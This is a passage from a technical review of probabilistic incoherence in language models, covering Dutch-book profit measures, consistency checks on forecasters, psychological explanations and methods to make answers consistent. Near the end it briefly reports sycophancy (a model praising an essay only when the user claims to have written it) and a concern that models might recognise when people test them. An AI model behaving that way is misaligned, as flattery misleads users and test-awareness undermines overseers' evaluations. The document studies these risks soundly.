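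The researchers also added seven remarks from the person requesting the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most raised the profit significantly, and the largest effects were about tenfold. The remarks about coffee and about a phone battery at 70 percent both had a clear effect, though neither has anything to do with the stock.

The two remarks with the largest effects are less clearly irrelevant than the others. In one, the person had a gut feeling that "the probability is around 70%", and in the other they felt optimistic "about this". The same words accompanied every question, so they suggested that an event was likely in one session and that its complement was likely in another. A model that gave the person's opinion a little weight would therefore be incoherent across sessions, even if its reaction in each session was reasonable. Suppose it would otherwise give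 0.30 to an event and 0.70 to its complement, and moves each answer a tenth of the way toward 0.70. The answers become 0.34 and 0.70, which allow a profit of 0.02, about ten times the usual figure. The remarks about coffee and the battery are thus better evidence of a fault in the model, although their effects were smaller.

Averaging repeated answers can never raise the mean profit, because the distance to the coherent set is a convex function, but it helped little here because the answers rarely varied. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs 95 percent of the time, and most of its incoherence was stable for a given prompt. This is a weaker finding than Potash's persistent incoherence, which also had to remain when the wording changed.

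Asking GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions in one prompt reduced the profit to about what rounding would cause. The model can then settle on probabilities for the four basic ranges and add them up to answer the rest. This fits Jhang's result that rating related statements together slightly reduced conjunction errors. The drop in profit shows that the model can apply the rules when it sees all the events, but people who ask one question at a time don't get this benefit. The questions in the prompt also have to cover related events, since pairing events that were not nested raised the profit.

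### A bookmaker who changes the price

A fixed limit on the total stake isn't the only way to keep the profit finite. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a bookmaker who changes the price as the bettor trades. Under their rule, a bettor who moves the price of an event from p to p′ earns

log p′ − log p if the event happens

log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it does not

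Economists call such a bookmaker a logarithmic market maker. The measure of incoherence is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee by moving the model's probabilities to new values.

For a statement and its negation, let a be the model's probability for A and b its probability for "not A". The second answer implies a probability of 1 − b for A. The bettor moves the price of A to some value x and the price of "not A" to 1 − x, and earns

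2 log x − log a − log(1 − b) if A is true

2 log(1 − x) − log(1 − a) − log b if A is false

The guaranteed profit is the smaller of the two. Raising x increases the first and reduces the second, so the best x makes them equal. Its log-odds are the average of the log-odds of a and 1 − b. Putting this x back into either line gives

V = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

The profit is zero when a + b = 1. For the pair 0.7 and 0.6, the best x is 0.555 and the profit is 0.095.

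Paleka and colleagues prefer this measure to the mostly linear ones that Fluri and colleagues used, because the linear ones treat a gap of 0.1 the same everywhere. They also propose a second measure, which compares the gap with the random error of a forecaster who estimates each probability by simulating the event many times. For negation, it is

|a + b − 1| ÷ √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001)

The table applies all these measures to three pairs of answers.

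| P(A) and P(not A) | Sum | Profit per unit staked | Logarithmic profit | Gap relative to random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 and 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.10 | 0.043 | 0.29 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.057 | 0.30 |

The sums of the first and third pairs differ from 1 by the same amount, so both pairs allow the same profit per unit staked. The logarithmic profit is more than five times as large for the third pair because it depends on ratios between the implied probabilities. The third pair's answers imply an 11 percent and a 1 percent chance that A is false, which differ by a factor of 11. The first pair's answers imply 50 and 60 percent, which are much closer in relative terms.

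The measures can also rank answers differently. The second pair is worse than the third by profit per unit staked but better by logarithmic profit. Neither ranking is correct for every purpose. The difference between a 1 and an 11 percent chance of disaster matters a great deal to someone buying insurance, but not to someone choosing the more likely of two outcomes. The logarithmic measure is also infinite if a model gives a probability of 1 to both a statement and its negation, so one such pair would make the average infinite.

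For small gaps near 0.5, the logarithmic profit is roughly the square of the gap. The pair 0.50 and 0.51, for example, gives a profit of only 0.0001. Small random differences therefore produce little profit, as Paleka and colleagues wanted. They count a check as failed when the profit reaches 0.01, which is about what a bettor could win if a model gave two rival parties a total probability of 110 percent.

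### Ten checks on forecasts from 2024

Paleka and colleagues test ten rules one at a time, each on groups of two to four questions, whereas Andrews and Sarkar score all the answers together.

| Check | Condition |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) |
| And | P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) |
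| Or | P(A or B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B) |

They built the groups from 242 questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and from a set of questions that a language model had written from news articles. All the outcomes were settled by late August 2024, so they could also compute Brier scores. They tested models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, some of them both with and without written reasoning.

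The next table gives the share of checks failed by OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of 2024. The last two columns show how strongly average logarithmic profit correlated with Brier score across all the forecasters. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | o1-mini failures, forecasting sites | o1-mini failures, news | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news |
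|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | 65% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | 60% | 63% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | 30% | 54% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |
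| All checks together | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The failure rates are now mainly of historical interest. For probabilities near 0.5, a negation pair fails when its sum differs from 1 by about 0.1 or more, and o1-mini failed on more than half of its pairs. Qwen3.8-27B's stated probabilities were off by that much far less often, though on a different task. The low failure rates for "consequence" and "and" don't show that o1-mini understood those relations better, because those rules only set limits on the probabilities.

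The conditional check had the strongest link with accuracy, probably in part because it is harder to pass with uninformative answers. A forecaster who says 0.5 to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks but fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. The resulting logarithmic profit is 0.069, about seven times the threshold. However, a forecaster who says 1 to everything passes the conditional check too, like the saturated readouts in Matta and colleagues' study.

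These correlations come from at most 14 forecasters, after Paleka and colleagues excluded any that were less accurate than always answering 0.5. Several were the same model with a different prompt, so the effective number is even smaller. Even with 14 independent forecasters, a correlation would have to be above about 0.53 in magnitude to differ clearly from zero, so the negative values are compatible with no relation. The results for the conditional and double conditional checks are more convincing because their correlations were high on both sets of questions.

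### Coherence and accuracy

In Andrews and Sarkar's study of newer models, arbitrage profit and Brier score had a rank correlation of 0.91. Better models may simply be both more coherent and more accurate, so this correlation doesn't show that coherence makes forecasts accurate, or even that researchers can use it to judge forecasts before the outcomes are known. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge this problem and compare their consistency checks with MMLU, a general test of knowledge. Error rates on MMLU correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 on the questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 on the news questions. The correlations for all the consistency checks together were only slightly higher, at 0.62 and 0.49. With so few forecasters, these differences are too small to show that consistency predicts forecasting accuracy better than general ability does.

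Memorization could also have raised the correlation in the stock study. Several of the 15 models were trained on data from after the sample period, and a model that had memorized the actual returns would have both a low Brier score and an arbitrage profit of zero. Memorization can't explain the results of GPT-OSS-120B, but it could affect the ranking of the others.

Comparing answers from the same model controls for general ability, but part of the relation Potash found this way follows from arithmetic alone. A more direct test is to make a model's answers more consistent and see whether they become more accurate. Paleka and colleagues did this with a method called ArbitrageForecaster, and accuracy did not reliably improve.

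This result is consistent with Predd and colleagues' theorem that, for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better in every outcome, because that guarantee covers the total over all the questions, not each answer. Dragonevskiy gives a version with a minimum gain. Moving to the nearest coherent set of answers, measured by straight-line distance, lowers the total squared error by at least the squared distance moved, whatever the outcome. If the claim turns out to be supported, moving the pair 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.55 and 0.45 changes the squared errors as follows.

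| Question | Squared error before | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|
| Is the claim supported? | 0.0900 | 0.2025 |
| Is the claim not supported? | 0.3600 | 0.2025 |
| Total | 0.4500 | 0.4050 |

The total falls by 0.045, the amount the bettor could win, but the answer to the first question becomes less accurate. Someone who asked only that question would have been better off with the original, incoherent answer.

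## Explanations from noise, wording and human-like bias

A Dutch book shows that a model's answers contradict each other, but not why. Several candidate explanations come from psychology, because people's probability judgments break many of the same rules. Each predicts a particular pattern of errors, which researchers can look for in language models.

### Misread memories

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, proposed that people follow the rules of probability but make random mistakes when they consult their memories. To judge how likely rain is, a person goes through remembered days and counts the rainy ones, misreading each day with probability d. If the true share of rainy days is P, the person correctly counts P(1 − d) of the days as rainy and wrongly adds (1 − P)d, so

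average judgment = P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = (1 − 2d)P + d

With d = 0.1, a true probability of 0.1 becomes 0.18 on average, and 0.9 becomes 0.82. The mistakes are random, but they pull judgments toward 0.5 because a rare event has more non-occurrences than occurrences to misread.

For a statement and its negation, the two pulls cancel:

[(1 − 2d)P + d] + [(1 − 2d)(1 − P) + d] = 1

For three options of which exactly one is true, they don't:

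(1 − 2d)(P₁ + P₂ + P₃) + 3d = 1 + d

With n options, the total is 1 + (n − 2)d. Psychologists had already found both patterns in people, whose probability judgments add up to about one on average for two complementary events and to more for longer lists.

The noise model also produces conjunction fallacies. If "rain and cold" is almost as likely as "cold", random mistakes will sometimes make the conjunction seem more likely. This can happen more than about half the time only if people misread conjunctions more often than single events, as Costello and Watts assumed in later work.

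### Caution about small samples

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, derived the same averages without any misreading. In their example, someone at a fair wonders how likely a throw is to hit a coconut, and can recall only one throw, which hit. Simple counting would make a hit certain. A more cautious person adds β imaginary hits and β imaginary misses, which with β = 1 gives (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two thirds. For N remembered or imagined cases,

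average judgment = (N·P + β) ÷ (N + 2β)

This is the noise model's formula with d = β/(N + 2β). For example, eight cases and β = 1 give d = 0.1. The predictions for negations and partitions are therefore the same, although here the pull toward 0.5 is a correction that makes individual estimates more accurate.

The judgments are incoherent because the person makes the same correction for every question. "Hits and falls" and "hits but stays up" each get β imaginary cases, but "hits", which covers both, gets β rather than 2β.

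The two theories explain conditional probability judgments differently. In the noise model, people divide one error-prone count by another, while in the Bayesian sampler they make a conditional judgment the same way as any other. Zhu and colleagues found that the Bayesian sampler predicted people's average judgments better.

The theories also predict different amounts of variation in repeated judgments. In the original noise model, a person rereads all m memories each time, so the variance is d(1 − d)/m for every event. In the Bayesian sampler, a person draws new cases each time, and the variance is N·P(1 − P)/(N + 2β)². This variance is largest when P is 0.5, so plotting it against the average judgment gives an inverted U.

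### Zhu and Griffiths's test

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for these patterns in GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They used 24 pairs of events. Half were about the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold", and half were about politics and society, such as Britain and Greece leaving the EU. For each pair of events A and B, they asked for the probabilities of A, B, "A and B", "A and not B", "B and not A", and "A or B". The models had to reply with only a number.

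The researchers combined the answers into eight expressions that equal zero for any coherent set of probabilities. Both theories predict that each expression's average depends only on the number of terms it adds minus the number it subtracts.

| Expression | Predicted average |
|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 |
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(B) − P(A and not B) | 0 |
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | d |
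| P(B) + P(A and not B) − P(A or B) | d |
| P(A and not B) + P(A and B) − P(A) | d |
| P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(B) | d |
| P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 2d |
| P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + 2P(A and B) − P(A) − P(B) | 2d |

All four models showed the human pattern, and their deviations grew with the surplus of added terms. Within each family, the larger model deviated less. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 made the answers slightly less coherent.

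Zhu and Griffiths also sent each prompt five times at temperature 1. The variance of the answers formed an inverted U, as it does for people. Larger models' answers varied less and were less biased toward the middle.

These results fit both theories, but also many others. Suppose a model turns every coherent probability P into aP + b. The eight averages are then 0, b or 2b, whatever the value of a. A model that added 0.05 to every answer would therefore give the same averages as one with d = 0.05. Testing the negation rule would distinguish the two models, because the probabilities of A and "not A" would add up to 1.10 for the first and 1 for the second. But Zhu and Griffiths didn't ask for the probability of "not A" alone. They note that always answering 0.5 would also produce the same pattern, though the models' answers varied too much for that.

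The inverted U is weak evidence too. Answers between 0 and 1 with an average of μ can't have a variance above μ(1 − μ), so answers that average near 0 or 1 must vary little. The pattern does count against the original noise model, which predicts equal variance for all events, but not against a version in which each judgment uses a new sample of memories.

Zhu and Griffiths preferred the Bayesian sampler because they saw a link to how language models learn. Under certain assumptions, predicting the next word is equivalent to Bayesian inference about a hidden quantity, which here would be the probability of the event. One assumption is that word order in the prompt doesn't matter, which they acknowledge may not hold for tokens.

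Even if the assumptions hold, the argument leaves out the step that causes incoherence. A Bayesian who starts with one prior over all four combinations of A and B will give coherent judgments on average. The sampler's judgments are incoherent because it uses a separate, identical prior for each question, which next-word prediction does not require.

The four models date from 2023 and answered without written reasoning. Results from later studies that asked newer models similar questions look different. In Imannezhad and colleagues' election task, GPT-5 gave probabilities for the four possible results in two states, and their sum differed from 1 by only 0.00108 on average. With four options, the noise model predicts a sum of 1 + 2d, so d could be at most about 0.0005. GPT-5 could see its last seven answers, which may have helped, but its probabilities show no sign of the older models' pull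 toward 0.5.

Jhang tested newer models on 15 pairs of events in the style of Costello and Watts, and computed P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B). This is one of the two expressions whose predicted average is zero for any d, so it can't detect the pull either.

### Support theory and other accounts of human judgment

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory in 1994. It holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, s, which depends on the evidence that it brings to mind, and

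judged probability of A rather than B = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose three equally strong candidates apply for a job, and each has a support of 1. Someone judging Anna's chances compares her with "someone else gets it". The other two candidates have a combined support of 2, but if that vague description has a support of only 1.5, Anna's probability is 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4. Judging the other two candidates the same way also gives 0.4 each, so the three probabilities add up to 1.2. Each candidate's probabilities of getting and not getting the job still add up to 1.

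The theory's most distinctive prediction is that unpacking an event, or describing it in more detail, makes it seem more probable. "A tax, corporate, patent or other type of lawyer" should seem more probable than "a lawyer", although they mean the same thing. Zhu and colleagues argue that sampling can explain both this effect and its opposite. In their account, common examples raise the estimate by helping a person recall cases, while rare examples lower it by making the person search for cases that are hard to find.

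Costello and Watts object that support theory has to assume that judgments of complementary events add up to one, whereas their model derives it.

Li and colleagues tested unpacking by comparing "the label is not X" with "the label is Y or Z". Under support theory, the more detailed second description should receive a higher probability, but Jev gave it 0.050 less and Qwen's first-token readout gave it 0.063 less. This is evidence against support theory, but it is not decisive, because every prompt had already named and defined all three labels, so the detailed description introduced no new possibilities. The format may also have contributed to Qwen's result, since "yes" and "no" together received less than 80 percent of the probability in 30 percent of its answers to the "Y or Z" questions.

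*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) links unpacking to another finding: when nineteen models translated words such as "likely" and "unlikely" into percentages, the percentages for opposite words did not add up to exactly 100. This isn't incoherence, because an event with an even chance is neither likely nor unlikely, so "unlikely" is not the negation of "likely". But a researcher who converts a model's words into numbers can create a negation gap that was not in the answers.

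Other theories concern only conjunctions. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* discusses one in which people average the probabilities of the two parts. The average of two different numbers is always above the smaller one, so this theory predicts a conjunction fallacy almost every time. GPT-5 rated only 18.8 percent of conjunctions more likely than one of their parts, so averaging can't be its usual method.

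Imannezhad and colleagues instead compare GPT-5 with early quantum models of judgment, which borrow their mathematics from physics. In these models, considering one event changes how a person judges the next. People who consider the more likely event first can rate a conjunction above the less likely event, but never above the more likely one. Nearly all of GPT-5's errors fit this pattern. Small random errors would also produce it, since they can push the estimate for a conjunction just above that for the less likely event, but rarely above that for the more likely one.

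### Testing the explanations on newer systems

The explanations make different predictions about three simple tests.

| Explanation | A statement and its negation | Three exclusive options | The same prompt repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise model | Sum to 1 on average | Sum to 1 + d | Answers vary equally for all events |
| Bayesian sampler | Sum to 1 on average | Sum to 1 + d | Answers vary most near 0.5 |
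| Support theory | Sum to 1 | Sum to more than 1 | No prediction |
| Sensitivity to wording | Any sum | Any sum | No prediction |

Jev's three single-label answers added up to 1.14 on average, which fits the first three explanations. In the noise model, that sum implies d = 0.14, and this value also predicts the average answer to each form of question.

| Question | Noise model with d = 0.14 | Jev |
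|---|---|---|
| The label is X | 0.380 (used to set d) | 0.380 |
| The label is Y or Z | 0.620 | 0.624 |
| The label is not X | 0.620 | 0.674 |

The noise model's prediction for "Y or Z" is very close, but its prediction for "not X" is off by 0.054. The model also can't produce an average judgment below 0.14 or above 0.86. Jev gave many answers outside that range, and these answers barely changed when Li and colleagues repeated the questions.

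That stability is an even bigger problem for the Bayesian sampler. With β = 1, five samples give roughly the right d, but judgments of an event with probability 1/3 would have a standard deviation of about 0.15. Jev's repeated answers differed by only 0.012 on average. Matching both the bias and the stability would take about 1,000 samples and a β of about 200, whereas Zhu and colleagues estimated a β of 0.27 from how often people use different probability phrases. In Andrews and Sarkar's study, GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers across five runs 95 percent of the time, so it is also hard to describe as drawing a few new samples for each question.

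The original noise model allows for stable answers, because a person with very many memories would make nearly the same proportion of mistakes every time. Mistakes could also have entered a language model during training and stayed fixed. But neither version can explain Qwen's first-token answers, which added up to 0.71. Both versions predict a total of 1 + d, which can't be below one because d is a probability. A total of 0.71 also contradicts support theory.

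None of these theories covers the readout either, although Qwen's negation errors reversed direction when the readout changed.

The direction of errors also differs between models. On compound claims described in words, Potash found that DeepSeek's direct answers averaged 0.19 higher in log-odds than its built-up ones, while Gemini's averaged 0.32 lower. If all the answers follow the Bayesian sampler's formula and a hidden condition z is either true or false, the average difference in probability is

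direct − built-up = d(1 − 2d) × (2P(z) − 1) × (P(X given z) − P(X given not z))

The first factor is positive for any d between 0 and 0.5, and the others depend only on the underlying probabilities. Two models with similar underlying probabilities should therefore err in the same direction, even if one has a much larger d. The predicted errors are also small. For the textile plant, d = 0.1 gives a difference of one percentage point.

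### Wording and familiar text

Sensitivity to wording fits the results that contradict the other explanations: probabilities that sum to above or below one, opposite errors in different models, and answers that stay the same when the prompt is unchanged. Potash's data also suggest that wording has a large effect. Even in DeepSeek, the model with the largest persistent share, only 44 percent of the variance in the residuals persisted across wordings. The rest came from rewording the questions or asking them again.

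Andrews and Sarkar found that wording unrelated to the event being forecast could change how coherent the forecasts were. GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts for the next day were more coherent when the introduction asked it to consider the next three days rather than the next two. Showing it a second stock's returns made its forecasts for the first less coherent, as did most of the irrelevant remarks the researchers added.

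Familiar wording can also hide a bias. In Imperatrice and colleagues' tests, Jev always solved the well-known conjunction problem but never the adapted version. It was always right or always wrong on 20 of the 30 other scenarios. Random noise would produce both right and wrong answers on most scenarios, so these errors must depend on the details of each text.

Li and colleagues' results also point to causes specific to each system. Jev and Qwen ranked the labels' likelihoods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but the sizes of their negation gaps correlated at only 0.18. If one general mechanism distorted similar probabilities in both systems, the gaps should have been large on many of the same items.

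The wording explanation rules out very little. It doesn't predict which wording will raise a probability, or by how much, so researchers have to measure the effect separately for each model and prompt.

### Text by many writers

A more specific explanation is that models learn from writers who disagree. Dragonevskiy considers two equally common authors, one who asserts a claim and one who denies it, each with a favorite style. Let ρ measure how closely style goes with author, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. A model that has learned to predict this text perfectly will give the claim these probabilities:

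(1 + ρ)/2 in the first author's style

(1 − ρ)/2 in the second author's style

If ρ is 0.4, these are 0.7 and 0.3, so a bettor can guarantee a profit of $0.40 by trading across the two styles. More data or a larger model wouldn't help, because the model already predicts the text perfectly.

However, disagreement between writers can't explain incoherence within a single style, because any mixture of coherent probabilities for a fixed set of statements is coherent. For example, if one writer gives a claim and its negation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.3 and 0.7, an equal mixture gives 0.6 and 0.4, which still add up to one. Dragonevskiy therefore attributes violations within one format to other causes, such as limited capacity.

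The explanation could still apply to negation if people who write "X is not true" tend to hold different opinions from people who write "X is true". That is plausible for political claims, but less so for Li and colleagues' questions, where the prompt defines every label and supplies the text to judge. The theorem also describes a model that only predicts text, while most systems in these studies had further training to answer questions.

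A model might also be incoherent because it copies the mistakes of individual writers. If so, it should reproduce the mistakes that most writers share. But when Imannezhad and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as particular Americans, it made about a third as many conjunction errors as those people had, and almost none of their errors on negation. Copying is therefore a poor explanation of GPT-5's answers, though it could still explain those of the older models whose errors resembled people's.

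## Attempts to make the answers consistent

Averaging repeated answers removed little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, and asking all the related questions at once helps only users who know which questions to include. Researchers have therefore tried correcting the answers afterwards, training models to be consistent, and designing a model with a coherent training target.

### Correcting answers afterwards

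The calculation of a bettor's largest guaranteed profit also produces a consistent set of probabilities, namely the prices to which the bettor would move the market. Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster to use these prices as improved forecasts. It answers a question in four steps:

1. It generates related questions, such as the negation or a paraphrase.
2. It asks a base model for the probability of each.
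3. It finds the consistent prices that maximize the bettor's guaranteed profit.
4. It returns the new price for the original question.

If the base model gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, ArbitrageForecaster returns 0.555 for the claim.

ArbitrageForecaster's results can still be inconsistent, because it generates a new set of related questions each time. Suppose the base model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. For the original question, ArbitrageForecaster compares 0.5 with 0.6 and returns about 0.55. For the paraphrase, it compares 0.6 with 0.7 and returns about 0.65, so the two answers are still about 0.1 apart.

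Applying the procedure to its own output sometimes helps. If the probabilities for successive paraphrases alternate between 0.5 and 0.7, one round brings them all to about 0.60. But if they rise by 0.1 with each paraphrase, every round leaves the gap between neighbors almost unchanged. Negation avoids this problem when the negation of "not A" is A, because starting from either question then gives the same pair.

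Paleka and colleagues tested up to four rounds with GPT-4o mini as the base model. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks that the program used, with the largest improvement on negation and the smallest on expected evidence. Using negation and paraphrase together improved consistency on both. However, consistency on other checks and accuracy did not reliably improve. The method also takes a lot of computation. With a check that uses two questions, each round doubles the number of forecasts, so four rounds take 16 forecasts for one answer.

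It is unsurprising that accuracy didn't improve, since a contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong. When Dragonevskiy moved the answers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to the nearest coherent set, accuracy rose from 52.7 to 61.2 percent on pairs of statements and negations, but fell from 50.0 to 46.8 percent on pairs that expressed the same statement in two ways. The model was close to guessing on the second kind of pair, so the correction had little knowledge to combine.

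Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) process a model's outputs to reduce its exposure to Dutch books and money pumps, a related repair that Andrews (2026) mentions in *Revealed Rationality*. A money pump is a series of trades that drains money from someone with circular preferences.

### Penalties during training

Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. To discourage contradictions, researchers can add a penalty:

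total loss = ordinary loss + λ × size of the violations

The weight λ sets how much consistency matters compared with the ordinary goal. Dragonevskiy reports that Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024) used a loss of this kind, tied to a fixed set of facts and rules. A model trained this way may still break rules outside that set.

Andrews, who also worked on the Dutch-book tests of stock forecasts, proposes using the arbitrage profit as the penalty. De Finetti's theorem is a representation theorem, which shows that behavior satisfies certain conditions if and only if some well-defined objective or set of beliefs could explain it. If the profit is zero, some coherent set of beliefs could explain the answers, so no further test of the same answers can show that they are incoherent. Calculating the profit requires no correct answers or human ratings, only questions whose logical relations are known.

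The best bet also determines how the penalty changes the answers. If bᵢ is the number of tickets on event i in that bet, then wherever the best bet is unique,

change in profit per unit increase in pᵢ = −bᵢ

Training therefore raises the probability of an event when the bettor buys tickets on it and lowers the probability when the bettor sells them. For the pair 0.7 and 0.6, the bettor sells half a ticket on each, so the penalty pushes both answers down equally, whether the claim is true or false.

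Andrews suggests fixing a role, such as a weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because answers given in different roles need not agree. Different answers to paraphrases of the same question would then count as violations. The same approach can be applied to preferences. If a model buys basket A when B is cheaper, and B when A is cheaper, no set of preferences under which more is better can explain both purchases. A third test checks whether one set of beliefs and one set of preferences could together explain a model's investments under uncertainty.

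Andrews's paper contains no training experiments, but Dragonevskiy ran several with a similar penalty, training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer questions about real facts. The penalty was the profit from two kinds of bet, one on a statement and its negation, and the other on the same statement in a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false question. The training also used a Brier score for statements whose truth was known. The table shows the profits on new statements, averaged over ten training runs for each method.

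| Training | Profit from negation (median) | Profit across formats (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and Brier score | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, Brier score and penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

Training on facts alone did not make the model more coherent. Adding the Brier score reduced the profit from negation, probably because it directly trains the model to assign a low probability to the negation of a true statement. Only the penalty reduced the profit across formats. It did not measurably reduce accuracy, which was 84.8 percent with the full method and 83.2 percent after training on facts alone.

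Some of the improvement carried over to a rule that the penalty did not cover. If one mountain is higher than a second, and the second is higher than a third, the first must be higher than the third. The profit from violations of this rule was 0.0036 before training, 0.020 after training on facts, and 0.0015 with the full method. In an earlier experiment, however, the profit from conjunctions stayed at about 0.07, its level before training.

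The improvement also depended partly on wording. Dragonevskiy trained another model, Phi-3.5-mini, with one Russian phrase for negation and tested it with another. The median profit was below 0.00001 with the training phrase and 0.0052 with the new one, which was still far below the 0.126 of a version trained without the penalty. The test statements came from the same templates as the training statements, so these results don't show how well the method works on ordinary text.

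Other kinds of training can also reduce incoherence. Andrews reports that Betz and Richardson (2023) made language models trained on artificial data more coherent through self-training, in which a model learns from its own outputs. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models to forecast real events, and arbitrage profits on Paleka and colleagues' benchmark fell even though the training did not target those profits.

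Chandak and colleagues' result makes sense because the correct probabilities are coherent, so a model that gets close enough to them must become nearly coherent too. A model can, however, be coherent without being close to the correct probabilities. Better calibration alone is a weaker goal than getting close to them, and it does not always improve coherence. Nemotron had a lower calibration error than the Llama model it came from but deviated more from the product rule.

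### Consistency as a general training goal

*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that consistency should be a general goal of training. Standard methods score each answer separately, so they can miss faults that appear only across answers. For example, a model might praise an essay when the user claims to have written it, but criticize the same essay when the user says a stranger wrote it. Either reply could seem reasonable alone, but together they show sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

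Pres and colleagues define a function φ that scores a group of related questions and answers. In its simplest form, φ is 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they are not. They describe three ways to use it:

- Reject inconsistent answers when the model generates them.
- Add the average value of φ, multiplied by a weight, to the quantity that training maximizes.
- Find consistent answers close to the model's own and train the model to give them. In practice, researchers often generate many answers, keep the consistent ones and train on those.

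They argue on practical grounds that checking whether two answers conflict is usually easier than writing a good answer. A language model can do much of the checking, which helps if developers are running out of new text for training. The same approach can cover many relations between answers. For instance, if a model learns that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan, it should reject the claim that the Meiji era was in Japan's feudal period.

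The paper makes an argument without reporting an experiment, and it presents earlier methods as examples of one general approach. Akyürek and colleagues (2024) trained models to draw the logical consequences of new facts. Damani and colleagues (2026) trained models to state probabilities that match how often their answers are correct, which requires an outside source of correct answers. Several other groups trained models to ignore misleading hints in a prompt. These studies support the idea that training can target relations between answers, but most don't test whether a model's probabilities follow the rules of probability.

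Pres and colleagues also cite Africa and Mani (2026), who found that consistency training could increase sycophancy in models built to study such problems. One possible reason is that a penalty for disagreement between answers doesn't determine which answer should change. In the essay example, the model could become consistent by praising the essay in both conversations.

Too much consistency could also make a model rigid where context should affect its answer, and Pres and colleagues do not argue for perfect consistency. They also discuss the concern that strong pressure to behave consistently might lead a model to form a stable representation of itself, which could help it plan strategically or recognize when people are testing it. They reply that a model should be easier to oversee if it reliably describes its own behavior. That depends on whether the descriptions are honest, which they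 acknowledge consistency alone doesn't guarantee.

### A predictor with a coherent target

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a different training target for Scientist AI, the project that also motivated Potash's tests. LawZero, the organization developing Scientist AI, explains in *The Case for Scientist AI* that the predictor would estimate the probability that a statement is true, whereas a language model initially learns which words come next.

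The predictor would learn from records that separate facts from claims. Measurements, computed results and proven statements count as facts. Most other text becomes a record of who said what. For example, the data might record that the Flat Earth Society said the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record is true, but the predictor would still have to estimate whether the claim is true.

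This could help when text comes from writers who disagree. Two records of opposite opinions can both be accurate, and the predictor has to estimate one probability for the underlying claim instead of imitating whichever writer's text the question resembles.

The target is a Bayesian posterior, the distribution that results from starting with prior probabilities for many possible explanations of the world and updating them on the data. If Pₙ is this distribution and Q is the predictor, the training loss J must satisfy

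J(Pₙ) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 whenever Q differs from Pₙ

Incoherent answers therefore cannot minimize the loss. If the predictor gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, at least one answer must differ from Pₙ, whose two probabilities add up to one, so the loss is positive. The loss also penalizes coherent answers that don't fit the evidence. If Pₙ gives the claim 0.9, answers of 0.5 and 0.5 have a positive loss even though no Dutch book exists against them.

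A second component, the Explainer, would propose intermediate statements that bear on a question. The predictor would estimate their probabilities and could average over them to reach an answer, much as Potash did for the question about the textile plant. Bengio and colleagues argue that an explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't support its conclusion must contain inconsistent probabilities, so J would penalize it. Suppose the predictor estimates how likely the Gazette is to be careful, and how likely the plant is to close if the Gazette is careful and if it isn't, and these estimates imply a 31 percent chance of closure. The predictor would be penalized if it used them to justify an answer of 80 percent.

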